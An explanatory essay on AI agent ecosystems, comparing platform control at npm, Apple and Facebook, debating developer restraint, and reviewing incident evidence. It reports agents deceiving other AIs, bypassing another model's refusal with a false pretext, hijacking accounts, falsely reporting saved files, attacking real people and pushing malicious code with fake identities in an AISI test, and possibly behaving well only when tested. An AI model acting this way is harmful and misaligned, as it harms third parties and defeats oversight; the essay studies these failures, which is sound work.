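A package on npm is a piece of reusable JavaScript code. A program may depend on hundreds of packages, many of which its developers have never heard of. In 2018, the volunteer behind event-stream, a package with nearly two million downloads a week, handed control of it to a stranger who had offered to maintain it. The stranger added a dependency containing code for stealing from users of a particular bitcoin wallet, and nobody noticed for about two months.

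In September 2025, attackers automated this kind of abuse with a worm called Shai-Hulud. When a programmer installed an infected package, the malware searched the computer for credentials and published them on GitHub. If it found a login for publishing on npm, it copied itself into that programmer's packages, which then infected the computers of people who installed them. Krebs on Security (2025) counted at least 187 infected packages on 16 September, and a week later the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported over 500 in its alert *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025).

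GitHub, which owns the npm registry, can inspect everything published there, but there is too much for humans to review. GitHub says that people publish more than 30,000 packages a day and that hundreds of new ones contain malicious code. It scans every version and has a person confirm each detection before acting. If the scanner wrongly flagged 1% of 30,000 daily packages, automatic removal would take down 300 harmless ones a day.

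GitHub stopped the worm from spreading by blocking uploads that contained its known traces, and announced stricter login rules for publishers. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) also describes a planned review period in which an owner must approve a package before it goes live. This should help when someone has stolen a publishing login, but not when the owner is the attacker, as with event-stream. The problem has continued, and in 2026 GitHub described a year-long pattern of attacks that spread malware to hundreds of projects.

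### How Apple won back control

Apple began selling the iPhone on 29 June 2007 with no official way to install outside programs, and told programmers to write web pages instead. Within weeks, hobbyists found flaws that let them install their own software, a practice known as jailbreaking. In October, Steve Jobs announced that Apple would publish a programming kit, and said it would take until February because Apple also had to protect users from viruses and privacy attacks. The App Store opened on 10 July 2008 with about 500 apps.

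App makers had to register with Apple, pay a yearly fee and submit each app and update for review. An iPhone would run only software that Apple had approved, unless someone had jailbroken it. Apple could remove an app from the store, and Steve Jobs confirmed in August 2008 that it could also disable copies already on people's phones.

Apple's App Store review has let malware through. In 2015, many Chinese developers used a tampered copy of Apple's programming software that put malicious code into their apps, and the apps passed review. But Apple knew which apps to remove and which companies to contact, and developers could publish clean versions through the same store.

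Apple's power to refuse apps was only one source of its control. Jailbreaking continued for years, but the App Store gave developers a way to reach customers and get paid, and it left most users with little reason to break into their phones. Apple also made the phone and its operating system, so it could fix the flaws that jailbreakers used. This control can hurt outside developers, because Apple can reject apps for commercial reasons as well as safety ones. In 2024, the EU's competition rules forced Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones in Europe.

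### AI models beside the four platforms

| Owner | Could it see what extensions did? | Could it withdraw access? | Could it identify the makers? | Could it undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Data requests, but not later use | Yes, but slowly | Often only as an account | No, and it could not count the victims |
| Chrome | The code, though checks missed attacks | Yes, even on users' computers | Not after a hidden sale or a stolen login | No, stolen data was gone |
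| npm | The code, though there was too much to review | Future downloads only | Not if someone stole the login | No, installed copies and stolen credentials remained |
| iPhone | The app, before release | Yes | Usually | Partly |
| Closed AI model | Requests and tool calls, but not their effects | Yes, within hours | Often only the account holder | No |
| Open-weight model | No | No | No | No |

The provider of a closed model is in much the same position as Facebook was, because it handles the requests but can't see their effects, though it can also filter the model's answers. If it keeps records, it may be able to reconstruct what an agent tried to do. Facebook's experience is a good argument for keeping records before anything goes wrong, even though doing so reduces privacy.

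It would be hard for a model provider to copy Apple. Leaving the iPhone meant buying another phone and giving up the apps bought for it, but an agent's operator can often change models by editing one setting. When Anthropic stopped covering OpenClaw under its subscriptions in April 2026, some users moved to other models. The developer of an open-weight model has even less control, because it can't close a gap in downloaded copies with a software update, as Apple could on the iPhone.

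The comparison also fails in a more basic way, because a scaffold's code doesn't determine what an agent will do. A reviewer with enough time can in principle find out what an extension will do by reading its code. A scaffold's code shows which tools an agent has, but how the agent uses them depends on the model, which responds partly to text that strangers write later. OpenClaw, for example, contained no code for attacking Scott Shambaugh. Requiring developers to submit all their code for review, as Chrome could for extensions, therefore wouldn't reveal everything an agent might do. The same reviewed code may also act quite differently if the operator changes the model.

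Most protections on the older platforms also assume that somebody has broken a rule. Kogan sold data he had agreed not to sell, and thieves published the Cyberhaven update and the npm worm. Bans and identity checks suit such cases, but they would not have helped with Lobstar Wilde, whose operator broke no rule and whose model misread its own balance. However, a model can recognise a harmful instruction and refuse it, whereas malicious code in an extension runs.

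The famous failures show that an owner who announces a restriction a year in advance gives people a year to collect what they want. They also support checking an extension again whenever its code or owner changes, which applies directly to MCP servers because they often change after people install them. A short delay before updates reached everyone would have limited the damage from both Cyberhaven and Shai-Hulud, if someone had been checking the updates in the meantime. These cases can't show how often extensions go wrong, and most of the millions of apps and packages probably harmed nobody.

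## Does a developer's restraint matter if outsiders add the features anyway?

A developer's restraint usually still matters, because outsiders who add a feature while the developer holds it back reach far fewer people than the developer would. The developer has even more influence through how it trains the model, since an agent loop accomplishes little until the model inside it can handle tools and long tasks. The main threat to restraint in either release or training comes from rival developers rather than hobbyists.

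### "Someone else will build it"

The argument that restraint is futile is that outsiders can add features cheaply. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train GPT-4 cost around $50 million. They also found that fine-tuning sometimes costs less than 0.01% as much as the original training, which for GPT-4 would be under $5,000. A feature this cheap will probably appear whether or not the developer approves. On this view, a developer that refuses to offer it loses customers without stopping outsiders from adding it.

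Latent Space argued in April 2023, when Auto-GPT was new, that whenever researchers fine-tune a model for a task, software engineers can wrap a program around an existing model to do the same job sooner, though less efficiently. OpenAI applied similar reasoning to whole models in its 2026 cybersecurity plan. It expects advanced hacking skills to reach beyond a few American companies before long, because techniques spread and competitors adapt.

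None of these sources concludes that restraint is pointless. Davidson and colleagues recommend safety margins, and OpenAI wants to get defensive tools to trusted users quickly. But anyone who justifies shipping a risky feature by saying others will do so anyway relies on the same premises.

### The case for holding back

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face argue for restraint on principle. They sort AI systems into five levels by how much the model controls. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between set paths; at the third, it calls tools; and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

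Mitchell and colleagues object to the highest level of autonomy, at which an agent writes and runs its own code without human control. If builders write all the code an agent can run, they can prevent it from communicating with third parties, for example, but an agent that writes its own can open security holes nobody foresaw. The researchers found many foreseeable harms from giving up all human control and no clear benefit. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error only by cross-checking warning systems.

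Hobbyists had arguably crossed this line in April 2023, when Auto-GPT began running code it had written. Mitchell and colleagues answer people who want full autonomy, but not people who think others will build it anyway. One of their examples, though, suggests that a developer's restraint still protects some people. They write that technology companies had refrained from releasing agents that buy things on their own because an agent connected to a bank account could drain it. Other builders had already given agents cryptocurrency wallets by then, but people who used only the big companies' assistants were not exposed to that risk.

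One argument that a developer's restraint still matters rests on defaults. A large developer's standard settings can reach hundreds of millions of people who never look for another tool, while an outsider's tool, like the unofficial calendar server, reaches only those who seek it out. Mitchell and colleagues don't make this argument, but their case needs something like it, because a company that declines to build an agent can't stop others from building one.

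The companies also didn't stay cautious about purchases. By November 2025, Perplexity's assistant was shopping on Amazon. Such restraint gives the developer time, and its value depends on how many people it covers and how the developer uses that time.

### The case for releasing early

OpenAI argues that holding back can make things worse, and cites its handling of GPT-2 as an example of the approach it has abandoned. In 2019, when it still expected powerful AI to arrive in a sudden leap, it initially withheld the model for fear of malicious use. Now that it expects gradual progress, it holds that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

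Anthropic applied this reasoning in October 2024, when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by looking at screenshots, moving the cursor and typing. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* explains that the company thought it better to introduce this ability while its models needed only modest safeguards than to wait until they were much more dangerous. At the time, Claude scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of computer tasks on which people generally score 70% to 75%. An agent that fails this often can't do much damage, but people can still learn from its mistakes.

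Suppose instead that a developer releases four models a year apart and withholds computer use until the fourth. Users then get computer use and three years of improvement in the model's skills on the same day, and nobody has had the chance to learn from watching the three weaker models use a computer.

Critics dispute both the history and the reasoning in OpenAI's post. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, points out that OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was already a form of learning by deployment (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*). He also thinks the post inclines the company to release models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, Fortune (2025) reported. MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of extinction from AI, objects in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that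 OpenAI doesn't make clear what it means by "continuous" progress and that its plan relies on unproven assumptions.

OpenAI said in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the downsides, such as speeding up an unsafe race, came to outweigh the benefits.

Brundage's point about GPT-2 suggests that restraint and gradual release can overlap. Anthropic released computer use early to programmers while holding it back from ordinary Claude users, a much larger group. Ordinary users on Macs got the feature about 17 months later, in March 2026, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that complex tasks could still take several attempts.

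A company can't fully rely on both the argument that outsiders will add a feature anyway and the argument that withholding it stores up a larger jump for later. The first depends on outsiders quickly adding whatever the developer withholds, but in that case somebody gets experience with the feature at every step and no large jump builds up. Both arguments can still be partly right, because outsiders might reach enough enthusiasts to undermine the developer's restraint but too few for banks, websites and the general public to adapt.

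### How much exposure a delay avoids

A simple sum shows what is at stake in the argument from defaults:

exposure avoided = (the developer's users − the users outsiders reach) × the length of the delay

Suppose a developer has 100 million users, outsiders would give 1% of them the feature anyway, and the developer waits six months. The delay avoids (100 million − 1 million) × 0.5 years = 49.5 million user-years of exposure, where a user-year is one person having the feature for one year. All these figures are invented, and changing them changes the answer a good deal:

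| Invented scenario | Exposure avoided, in user-years |
|---|---|
| Outsiders reach 1% of users; six-month delay | 49.5 million |
| Outsiders reach 30% of users; six-month delay | 35 million |
| Outsiders reach 1% of users; one-month delay | 8.25 million |
| Outsiders reach 1% of users; six-month delay; after two months, 20 million others switch to a rival that has the feature | 42.8 million |

A developer's restraint would be futile if outsiders reached nearly everyone, or did so almost at once, but they seldom come close. By one estimate, about 135,000 OpenClaw installations were running in April 2026, which would be 0.14% of a user base of 100 million. The number reached should include people who turn to an outside tool only because the official one lacks the feature, so outsiders would reach more people with a popular feature than with an obscure one.

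However, this calculation treats every user as equally risky, and the people who seek out third-party agents are probably not typical. They include MJ Rathbun's operator and Nik Pash, who both gave their agents a lot of freedom. If each person using an outside tool creates 50 times as much risk as someone using the official version, the 1 million enthusiasts create as much risk as 50 million ordinary users. The delay then removes 99 ÷ (99 + 50), or 66%, of the total risk for those six months. At 500 times the risk, it removes only 17%.

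The table omits some ways rivals can respond. A competitor that wins 20 million users by offering the feature may have weaker safeguards, which would leave those users worse off than if the first developer had released it. Some OpenClaw users moved to other companies' models in April 2026, but they did so because of price. A competitor might also wait because the first developer did, which would protect more people than the sum includes.

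The sum also leaves out what people lose by waiting. An assistant that can use a computer could greatly help somebody who can't use a mouse, and a delay withholds it from that person too. If the developer fixes nothing during the six months, the same users meet the same faults afterward.

### Why similar loops work better now

The argument that restraint is futile is weakest where it assumes that a feature consists only of the scaffold. In the spring of 2023, Auto-GPT could search, save notes and run code, but it accomplished little. Agents in 2026 use much the same loop and finish long programming tasks, partly because the models are better. Latent Space predicted in 2023 that engineers' wrappers would beat specially trained models, but it also noted that GPT-4 was weak at planning and that reliable agents would probably need better models.

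To measure how much of the early improvement came from training, METR (2024) ran several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as building a web server, fixing faulty computers and answering questions using the web. Each version had the same simple scaffold, which provided a command line and Python, except that the least-trained version also had an example added to its prompt. That version had been through only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and succeeded on 5% of the tasks. The version OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training, succeeded on 30%.

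METR then kept the model fixed and improved the scaffold, adding tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. In the most elaborate version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on nearly 9,000 human ratings, chose among them. The success rate rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Auto-GPT did noticeably worse than METR's simple loop with the same model.

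About three-quarters of the total gain came from OpenAI's training and a quarter from METR's scaffold. This split is rough. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, and more work would probably have narrowed the gap. OpenAI's training also taught GPT-4 to follow instructions in general, which helps with chat as much as with agent work. METR could not train the model as thoroughly as OpenAI, so the experiment may understate what a well-funded outsider could add.

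Newer results fit the same pattern. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports how more than 80 models did on 500 real software repairs in a minimal loop with only a command line as a tool. Scores ranged from 7.8% for Command A to 97% for Claude Opus 5. Since every model used the same loop, the difference came from the models. But they also differ in size and pretraining, so the benchmark can't show how much of the gap is due to training for agent work.

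Vals AI also has scores for two of these models in scaffolds that their developers built:

| Model | Minimal loop | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6%, at $1.92 a task | 85.8%, at $0.67 a task |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6%, at $1.36 a task | 76.4%, at $0.65 a task |

The simple loop was more accurate, but it cost two to three times as much, so the developers' scaffolds may just stop sooner. On a different set of tasks, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither product outperformed METR's default scaffolds with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

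Work on scaffolds doesn't always improve performance. Vaughan's *Don't Blame the LLM* (2026) describes a study that ran 35 successive releases of the coding scaffold Qwen Code with the same model. The share of tasks solved varied between 23% and 39%, with no statistically significant upward trend. The researchers used only 50 tasks, so chance could explain much of the variation and could also hide a modest improvement.

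Other evidence suggests that scaffolds can change a model's performance substantially. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly after Epoch updated its version of the benchmark, which included a better scaffold. Some models' scores differ by tens of points between scaffolds. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found smaller differences in accuracy, at most 8 points within a model, but some scaffolds used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others. A builder who makes an agent 40 times cheaper to run may let many more people use it, even if the agent is no more skilled.

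The largest recent gains from scaffolds have mostly involved models that developers had already trained to use tools. A good scaffold can draw out much more of a model's ability than a poor one, but the model must already have that ability.

### Training for agency is a choice

Developers make models better at agent work largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. A commenter on the online essay *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* expected agents to improve more through this kind of feedback on whole tasks than through scaffolds that divide the work into steps people can follow. That has largely happened. For example, Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling 2 Small on long programming tasks.

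The choice of training tasks probably also affects what agents are good at. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* cites METR's suggestion that agents do unusually well on one set of programming tasks because the tasks are precisely specified, because companies already train on similar ones, or both. In the essay's own analysis, simple properties of the tasks didn't easily explain agents' strengths. Training could therefore be the explanation, but the analysis doesn't establish that.

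Developers have also published many of the parts that outsiders use. OpenAI gave GPT-4 a standard format for calling functions, which one of METR's scaffolds used. Anthropic published MCP and released computer use with sample code for running it. Even the minimal loop now depends on such features. According to SWE-bench, early versions picked commands out of the model's ordinary text, while version 2 uses tool calls. Builders can manage without a standard format, as Auto-GPT's did by describing one in the prompt, but they had to put up with more errors. So when a developer points out that outsiders are adding a feature anyway, the developer may itself have trained the model to use that feature and written the instructions.

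A developer could slow the growth of agents by doing less of this training, but it can't easily choose which agents to slow. Anthropic trained Claude to use a computer on just a few simple programs, including a calculator and a text editor, and was surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other software. The persistence that lets a model finish a long programming job probably also helps it run someone's email unattended. A developer that trained less to prevent the email use would have to give up some of the programming ability, which is one of the main things its customers pay for.

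### Holding back a model in training

OpenAI slowed its training in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had hacking skills at the level it calls critical, and said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards. Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

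Hobbyists could not fill this gap because they did not have the model, so a pause in training is much harder to get around than a missing feature in an app. But the pause is temporary, and OpenAI had security reasons for it that had little to do with email or shopping agents. It shows that a developer can pace its models, but not that any developer has done so to slow the spread of agents.

The argument that restraint is futile because someone else will add the features is much stronger when that someone is another company with the money to train models. On Vals AI's benchmark, models from the open-weight developers DeepSeek and Z.AI scored 96.4% and 95.4%, within two points of Claude Opus 5. The benchmark has become too easy to separate the best models, and Vals AI no longer runs it on new ones, so the gap on harder work is probably larger. Still, by September 2026, a developer that had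 declined to train its models for agent work would have done little to limit the world's access to AI that can make ordinary software repairs.

### What would settle the disagreement

A developer could repeat METR's experiment on a current model. It would train two copies of the same pretrained model, one with long agent tasks and one without, and run both in a minimal loop and in the best outside scaffolds. If the scaffolds made the copy without agent training perform nearly as well as the other, withholding that training would achieve little. Outsiders can't easily do this with closed models, because they don't have the partly trained versions.

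The argument from defaults depends on whether official or third-party agents cause most of the harm. Researchers would need the number of serious incidents per user-year for each group. If a small minority running outside scaffolds caused most of the damage, developers would do better to work on those cases than to delay features for everyone else. Published incidents can't supply these rates, because an agent that publicly attacks a volunteer gets more attention than one that quietly deletes the wrong folder.

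Researchers could judge how rivals respond to a delayed feature by looking at past delays and measuring how soon a competitor offered the feature and how many users left to get it. Anthropic's April 2026 change is a poor test because it raised a price without removing a feature.

Proponents of early release expect lessons from a weak version to make later ones safer. Computer use offers a partial test. Anthropic's safety teams had already identified prompt injection as a concern when the company introduced the feature in October 2024. In 2026, injection attacks by Li and colleagues on agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 still succeeded far more often in some scaffolds than in others. After more than a year's warning, some builders had designed a much safer scaffold, but others had not adopted its protections.

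## Can outsiders' experiments give early warning?

Outsiders' experiments can expose common, obvious failures before most people use a feature, but they are poor evidence that rare or well-hidden failures don't exist.

The optimistic case is that enthusiasts try new affordances first, on a small scale and in public. If an agent empties its owner's wallet, one person loses money, others read about it, and developers can fix the fault before they offer the feature to millions. Volunteers would then supply the small failures that iterative safety needs. For this to work, five things have to be true:

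- The experiment comes before wide use.
- Somebody notices the failure and reports it.
- Investigators can trace the cause.
- The experiment resembles later use closely enough for its lessons to carry over.
- Somebody who hears the warning can act on it in time.

### ChaosGPT

In early April 2023, within a week of Auto-GPT's public demo, a user told a copy of it to "destroy humanity", achieve global dominance and attain immortality. The user also turned on continuous mode, which let the agent act without waiting for approval. VICE's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* describes how the agent, called ChaosGPT, searched Google for the most destructive weapons, settled on a Soviet nuclear bomb from 1961 and tweeted to attract followers interested in such weapons. It also asked a second AI agent for help. When that agent replied that it worked only for peace, ChaosGPT planned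 to deceive it into ignoring its instructions, failed, and went back to searching Google. ChaosGPT had no effect on the world beyond posting two tweets to an account with 19 followers.

The ChaosGPT experiment came early and was easy to notice, since a video of it drew more than 119,000 views in a week, according to Know Your Meme. But it was harmless because, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* pointed out, ChaosGPT had neither the intelligence nor the means to use a dangerous weapon. It also didn't test the best model available, since it ran on GPT-3.5, the predecessor of GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*.

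Still, ChaosGPT showed two things that didn't depend on the model's skill. The first was that someone will give an agent a harmful goal. The newsletter called this an example of the "unilateralist's curse", in which many people have access to a dangerous tool and it takes only one of them to misuse it. The second was that an agent may try to trick another AI that stands in its way. ChaosGPT's trick failed, but three years later a user reported that Claude Code had got around Gemini's refusal to transcribe a video by claiming that the transcript was for people with hearing impairments.

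### Who gets the model first

Outsiders often give models a new way to act before developers do, as they did with Google Calendar. But a developer's own staff see a new model's strongest skills first, because they use it before anyone else. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the model's most concerning behaviour emerged during Anthropic's internal use, after a 24-hour review had cleared it for wider use by staff.

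Hobbyists may never get access to restricted models such as Mythos 5, so public experiments can warn developers about new uses of models already on sale, but seldom about the most capable ones.

### Nearly 700 reports from X

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, has compiled one of the largest public collections of failures by AI agents, with funding from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs looked for cases in which an AI system acted against its user's or developer's wishes, hid what it was doing, or both. They searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat.

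The search returned about 3.4 million posts. A cheap language model filtered out the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 on the strength of its evidence, with instructions to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. After the researchers merged duplicates, 698 incidents had scores of 5 or more.

On a sample of 52 posts, the model's scores matched the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts matched each other. But 516 of the 698 incidents scored 5, which allows for partial evidence or some doubt about credibility. Had the researchers required a 6, they would have counted only 182 incidents. No incident scored 9, and only the attack on Scott Shambaugh scored 8.

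Some of the cases show faults that a test of the model alone could easily miss. One agent lost its access to Discord and took over another agent's account to keep posting. Claude Opus 4.6 told a user, who asked twice, that it had saved some files that existed only in its context. The files disappeared when the context was condensed to save space.

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. The number of posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, so growing talk about AI misbehaviour doesn't fully explain the increase. But nobody knows how many agents were running. If a million people used agents in the first month and 4.9 million in the last, the rate would have been 65 incidents per million users in both months. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that more capable models, wider use and changes in reporting could each have contributed.

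Posts on X are also a biased sample that over-represents technology professionals and dramatic failures. Employees may not be allowed to share what happened at work, and people with less technical knowledge may not realise that anything went wrong. The most serious gap is successful deception, which users can't report because they don't notice it. Faked screenshots and exaggerated stories inflate the count, although the scoring was meant to exclude them.

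Even so, searching for incidents directly finds many that other methods miss. The AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news stories, had only a small fraction of the 698. It added 148 incidents of all kinds between May and July 2026 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026). The think tank's ongoing project, the Loss of Control Observatory, recorded more than 300 in July alone, nearly double the June figure (OECD, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, 2026). Eastern Eye (2026) puts the 2026 total by late August at more than 1,600, mostly from software developers who used AI at work.

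Developers can see much more than this. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes an Axios report from September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes. These probably range from trivial to serious, so the figure isn't comparable with the observatory's. But it suggests the public record contains only a small part of what companies know. The observatory has asked companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026).

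### What OpenClaw users report

Reports from users of a single scaffold are easier to connect to a particular design. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email* (2026), Akhond, Khatun and Uddin collected more than 25,000 posts published between January and July 2026 on 13 Reddit forums related to OpenClaw. Two language models independently checked the posts for security concerns, and both flagged 1,218. People then read all of these and kept 162.

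The researchers also kept 180 of the 358 issues labelled as security-related on OpenClaw's GitHub page. Across both sources, they counted 521 weaknesses. Of these, 35% concerned access, such as when an agent had broader permissions than its owner intended. One user who had connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram complained that it began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission.

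By the time of the study, 137 of the 180 GitHub issues were closed, although an issue can be closed without a fix. Akhond and colleagues treat all these reports as concerns rather than confirmed vulnerabilities, and don't estimate how common the problems are. Their sources also leave out private company deployments and failures that no user noticed.

The study illustrates how much work it takes to turn public complaints into a warning. Fewer than 1% of the posts were relevant, and human reviewers rejected seven of every eight that the two models had flagged. An ordinary company with a new agent product may not have anyone doing this work.

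### The AISI incident of July 2026

UK AISI is an outside tester, but it has far more money, expertise and access than a hobbyist. In July 2026, it asked agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately allowing internet access and switching off the developers' filters against hacking. Its *Incident Report* says that agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 runs.

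AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

The activity began on 25 July, but AISI did not discover it until 28 July, when a general security alert flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff then stopped every run within about an hour. They had no system for watching the agents as they worked. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said of this and several similar incidents at AI companies (Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*).

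Complete records don't guarantee that anyone will find the failures in them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own security tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts. When Anthropic checked these in August, it found a fourth case, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. By then, the public had been using Opus 4.6 for about six months. Anthropic later scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

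### Finding the cause

AISI could investigate its incident properly because it had the transcripts and could rebuild the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran Mythos 5 in simulated versions of the exercise. They found that it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar problems, though less prominently.

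A government research team took almost three months from the incident's discovery to reach that finding. The finding also changed AISI's explanation, which had first listed contributing causes such as a hard task, open internet access and faulty instructions that made some agents believe the task had no legitimate solution. A better-designed test would remove those causes, but not a tendency to invent reasons why real people don't count.

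Evidence from hobbyists' agents is usually thinner. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe an agent that gave away about 5% of a cryptocurrency's supply after a stranger asked for a small sum, and they attribute this to manipulation by the stranger. The details match the mistaken gift by the agent Lobstar Wilde, whose owner had its logs and blamed memory lost in a crash. Preventing manipulation would require a model that is more suspicious of strangers, while preventing memory loss would require a scaffold that saves the agent's state. Several of the OpenClaw users on Reddit complained that they had no logs to show what their agents had done.

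### How far the sample resembles later use

AISI's test was unlike ordinary use because customers don't get Mythos 5 with that access and those filters removed. AISI doesn't know how likely the behaviour is in other settings. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of an AI "going rogue" can hide the human decisions behind such an incident.

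She is right that AISI had asked the agents to hack, but their target was a simulated network, and some went beyond it even when they had everything they needed to finish the task as intended. The incident is therefore decent evidence that a capable agent with a hard goal may exceed its instructions, but weak evidence about how an agent that books dental appointments would behave.

Enthusiasts' agents are closer to what later users will run, but enthusiasts differ from those users. Most of the harm in the X posts was limited or easy to repair, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues think one reason is that agents mainly worked with code and data, which programmers can often restore from backups. A small business that connects the same agent to its payroll may have no backup and no one who can read a log, so a fault that was only a nuisance to an enthusiast could cause the business a serious loss.

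Stein's counts of tool downloads help a little, because they show which abilities are spreading and therefore which experiments to watch, but they don't show how often the tools fail.

### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose someone runs an agent 1,000 times and it never fails. If each run has the same chance of failure, p, and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record is:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

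If an agent fails in 0.3% of runs, the chance that it completes 1,000 test runs without a failure is about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, 1,000 clean runs therefore rule out failure rates above about 0.3%, but not lower rates. As a rule of thumb, n clean runs rule out rates above about 3 divided by n. If a developer then released the agent to the public and people ran it a million times, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean about 3,000 failures.

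| Independent runs without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures in a million runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

AISI's results show that a few clean runs prove little. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. The other five models never misbehaved, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. Nine clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of 28%, which is higher than the rate for Mythos 5.

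The same calculation applies to the Reddit search. Akhond and colleagues checked 200 of the posts that both language models had rejected and found none that were relevant, but up to 1.5% of the rejected posts could still be relevant. The models may have rejected nearly 24,000 posts, so this check alone can't rule out some 350 missed posts, more than twice the 162 found. The researchers sensibly describe their counts as lower bounds.

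Real runs are rarely independent, which makes a clean record even weaker evidence. In AISI's test, an agent left accounts and instructions behind, and later agents found and used them. Hobbyists also copy each other's settings. In the extreme case where 1,000 runs came from ten people and each person's runs were near-copies, they would amount to ten independent runs, and a clean record could not rule out failure rates up to 26%.

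Outsiders' experiments can also expose rare failures that a test team might miss, because a crowd can run an agent far more often. If an agent fails once in 1,000 runs, 10,000 runs by enthusiasts will almost certainly produce at least one failure. But if people notice and report only one failure in a hundred, the chance that any failure is reported is only about 10%. Better logs and easier reporting could therefore improve early warning more than adding enthusiasts would.

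### How quickly warnings lead to changes

Developers and builders have changed products because of outsiders' findings, sometimes quickly:

| Outsiders' finding | What followed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Koi found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub | OpenClaw's maintainers added user reports and malware scans | Days |
| Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards | Anthropic trained a new classifier | About two and a half weeks |
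| AISI reported Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions | Anthropic published a post on its safety work, with its analysis of the incident still under way | 27 days |
| A user reported on X that Replit's coding agent had misbehaved | Replit updated the agent | Not given |

The Fable 5 case is the clearest example of a developer acting on an outside warning, but the fault was of a familiar kind and lay in a filter the company controlled. Anthropic could test the repair against the researchers' technique and measure the result.

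A fault in how a model pursues its goals is harder to fix, and it is harder to tell whether a fix has worked. Anthropic was still analysing the AISI incident when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) on 31 August. By late October, Anthropic and AISI had both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness that they were being tested.

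Scaffold builders can often respond with ordinary software changes. After a complaint on GitHub that users couldn't easily check an agent's actions in advance, OpenClaw's maintainers added a screen that shows pending actions and asks for approval. After another complaint, they improved the logs to make prompt injection easier to detect. These changes help regardless of which model the operator uses.

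Warnings also have to reach someone with the authority to act. Governments currently have no obvious threshold for intervening. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* proposes five severity levels to help policymakers decide when a loss of control calls for action.

### When good behaviour doesn't last

The main objection to relying on such experiments is that a model may behave well while it is weak or watched, but not later. A weak agent may fail to do harm only because it lacks the skill, as ChaosGPT did. A stronger one may behave well because it recognises a test. Describing the first worry to The Guardian, as quoted by Claw Times, Tommy Shaffer Shane compared today's agents to "slightly untrustworthy junior employees" who might within a year become very capable senior ones scheming against their employer.

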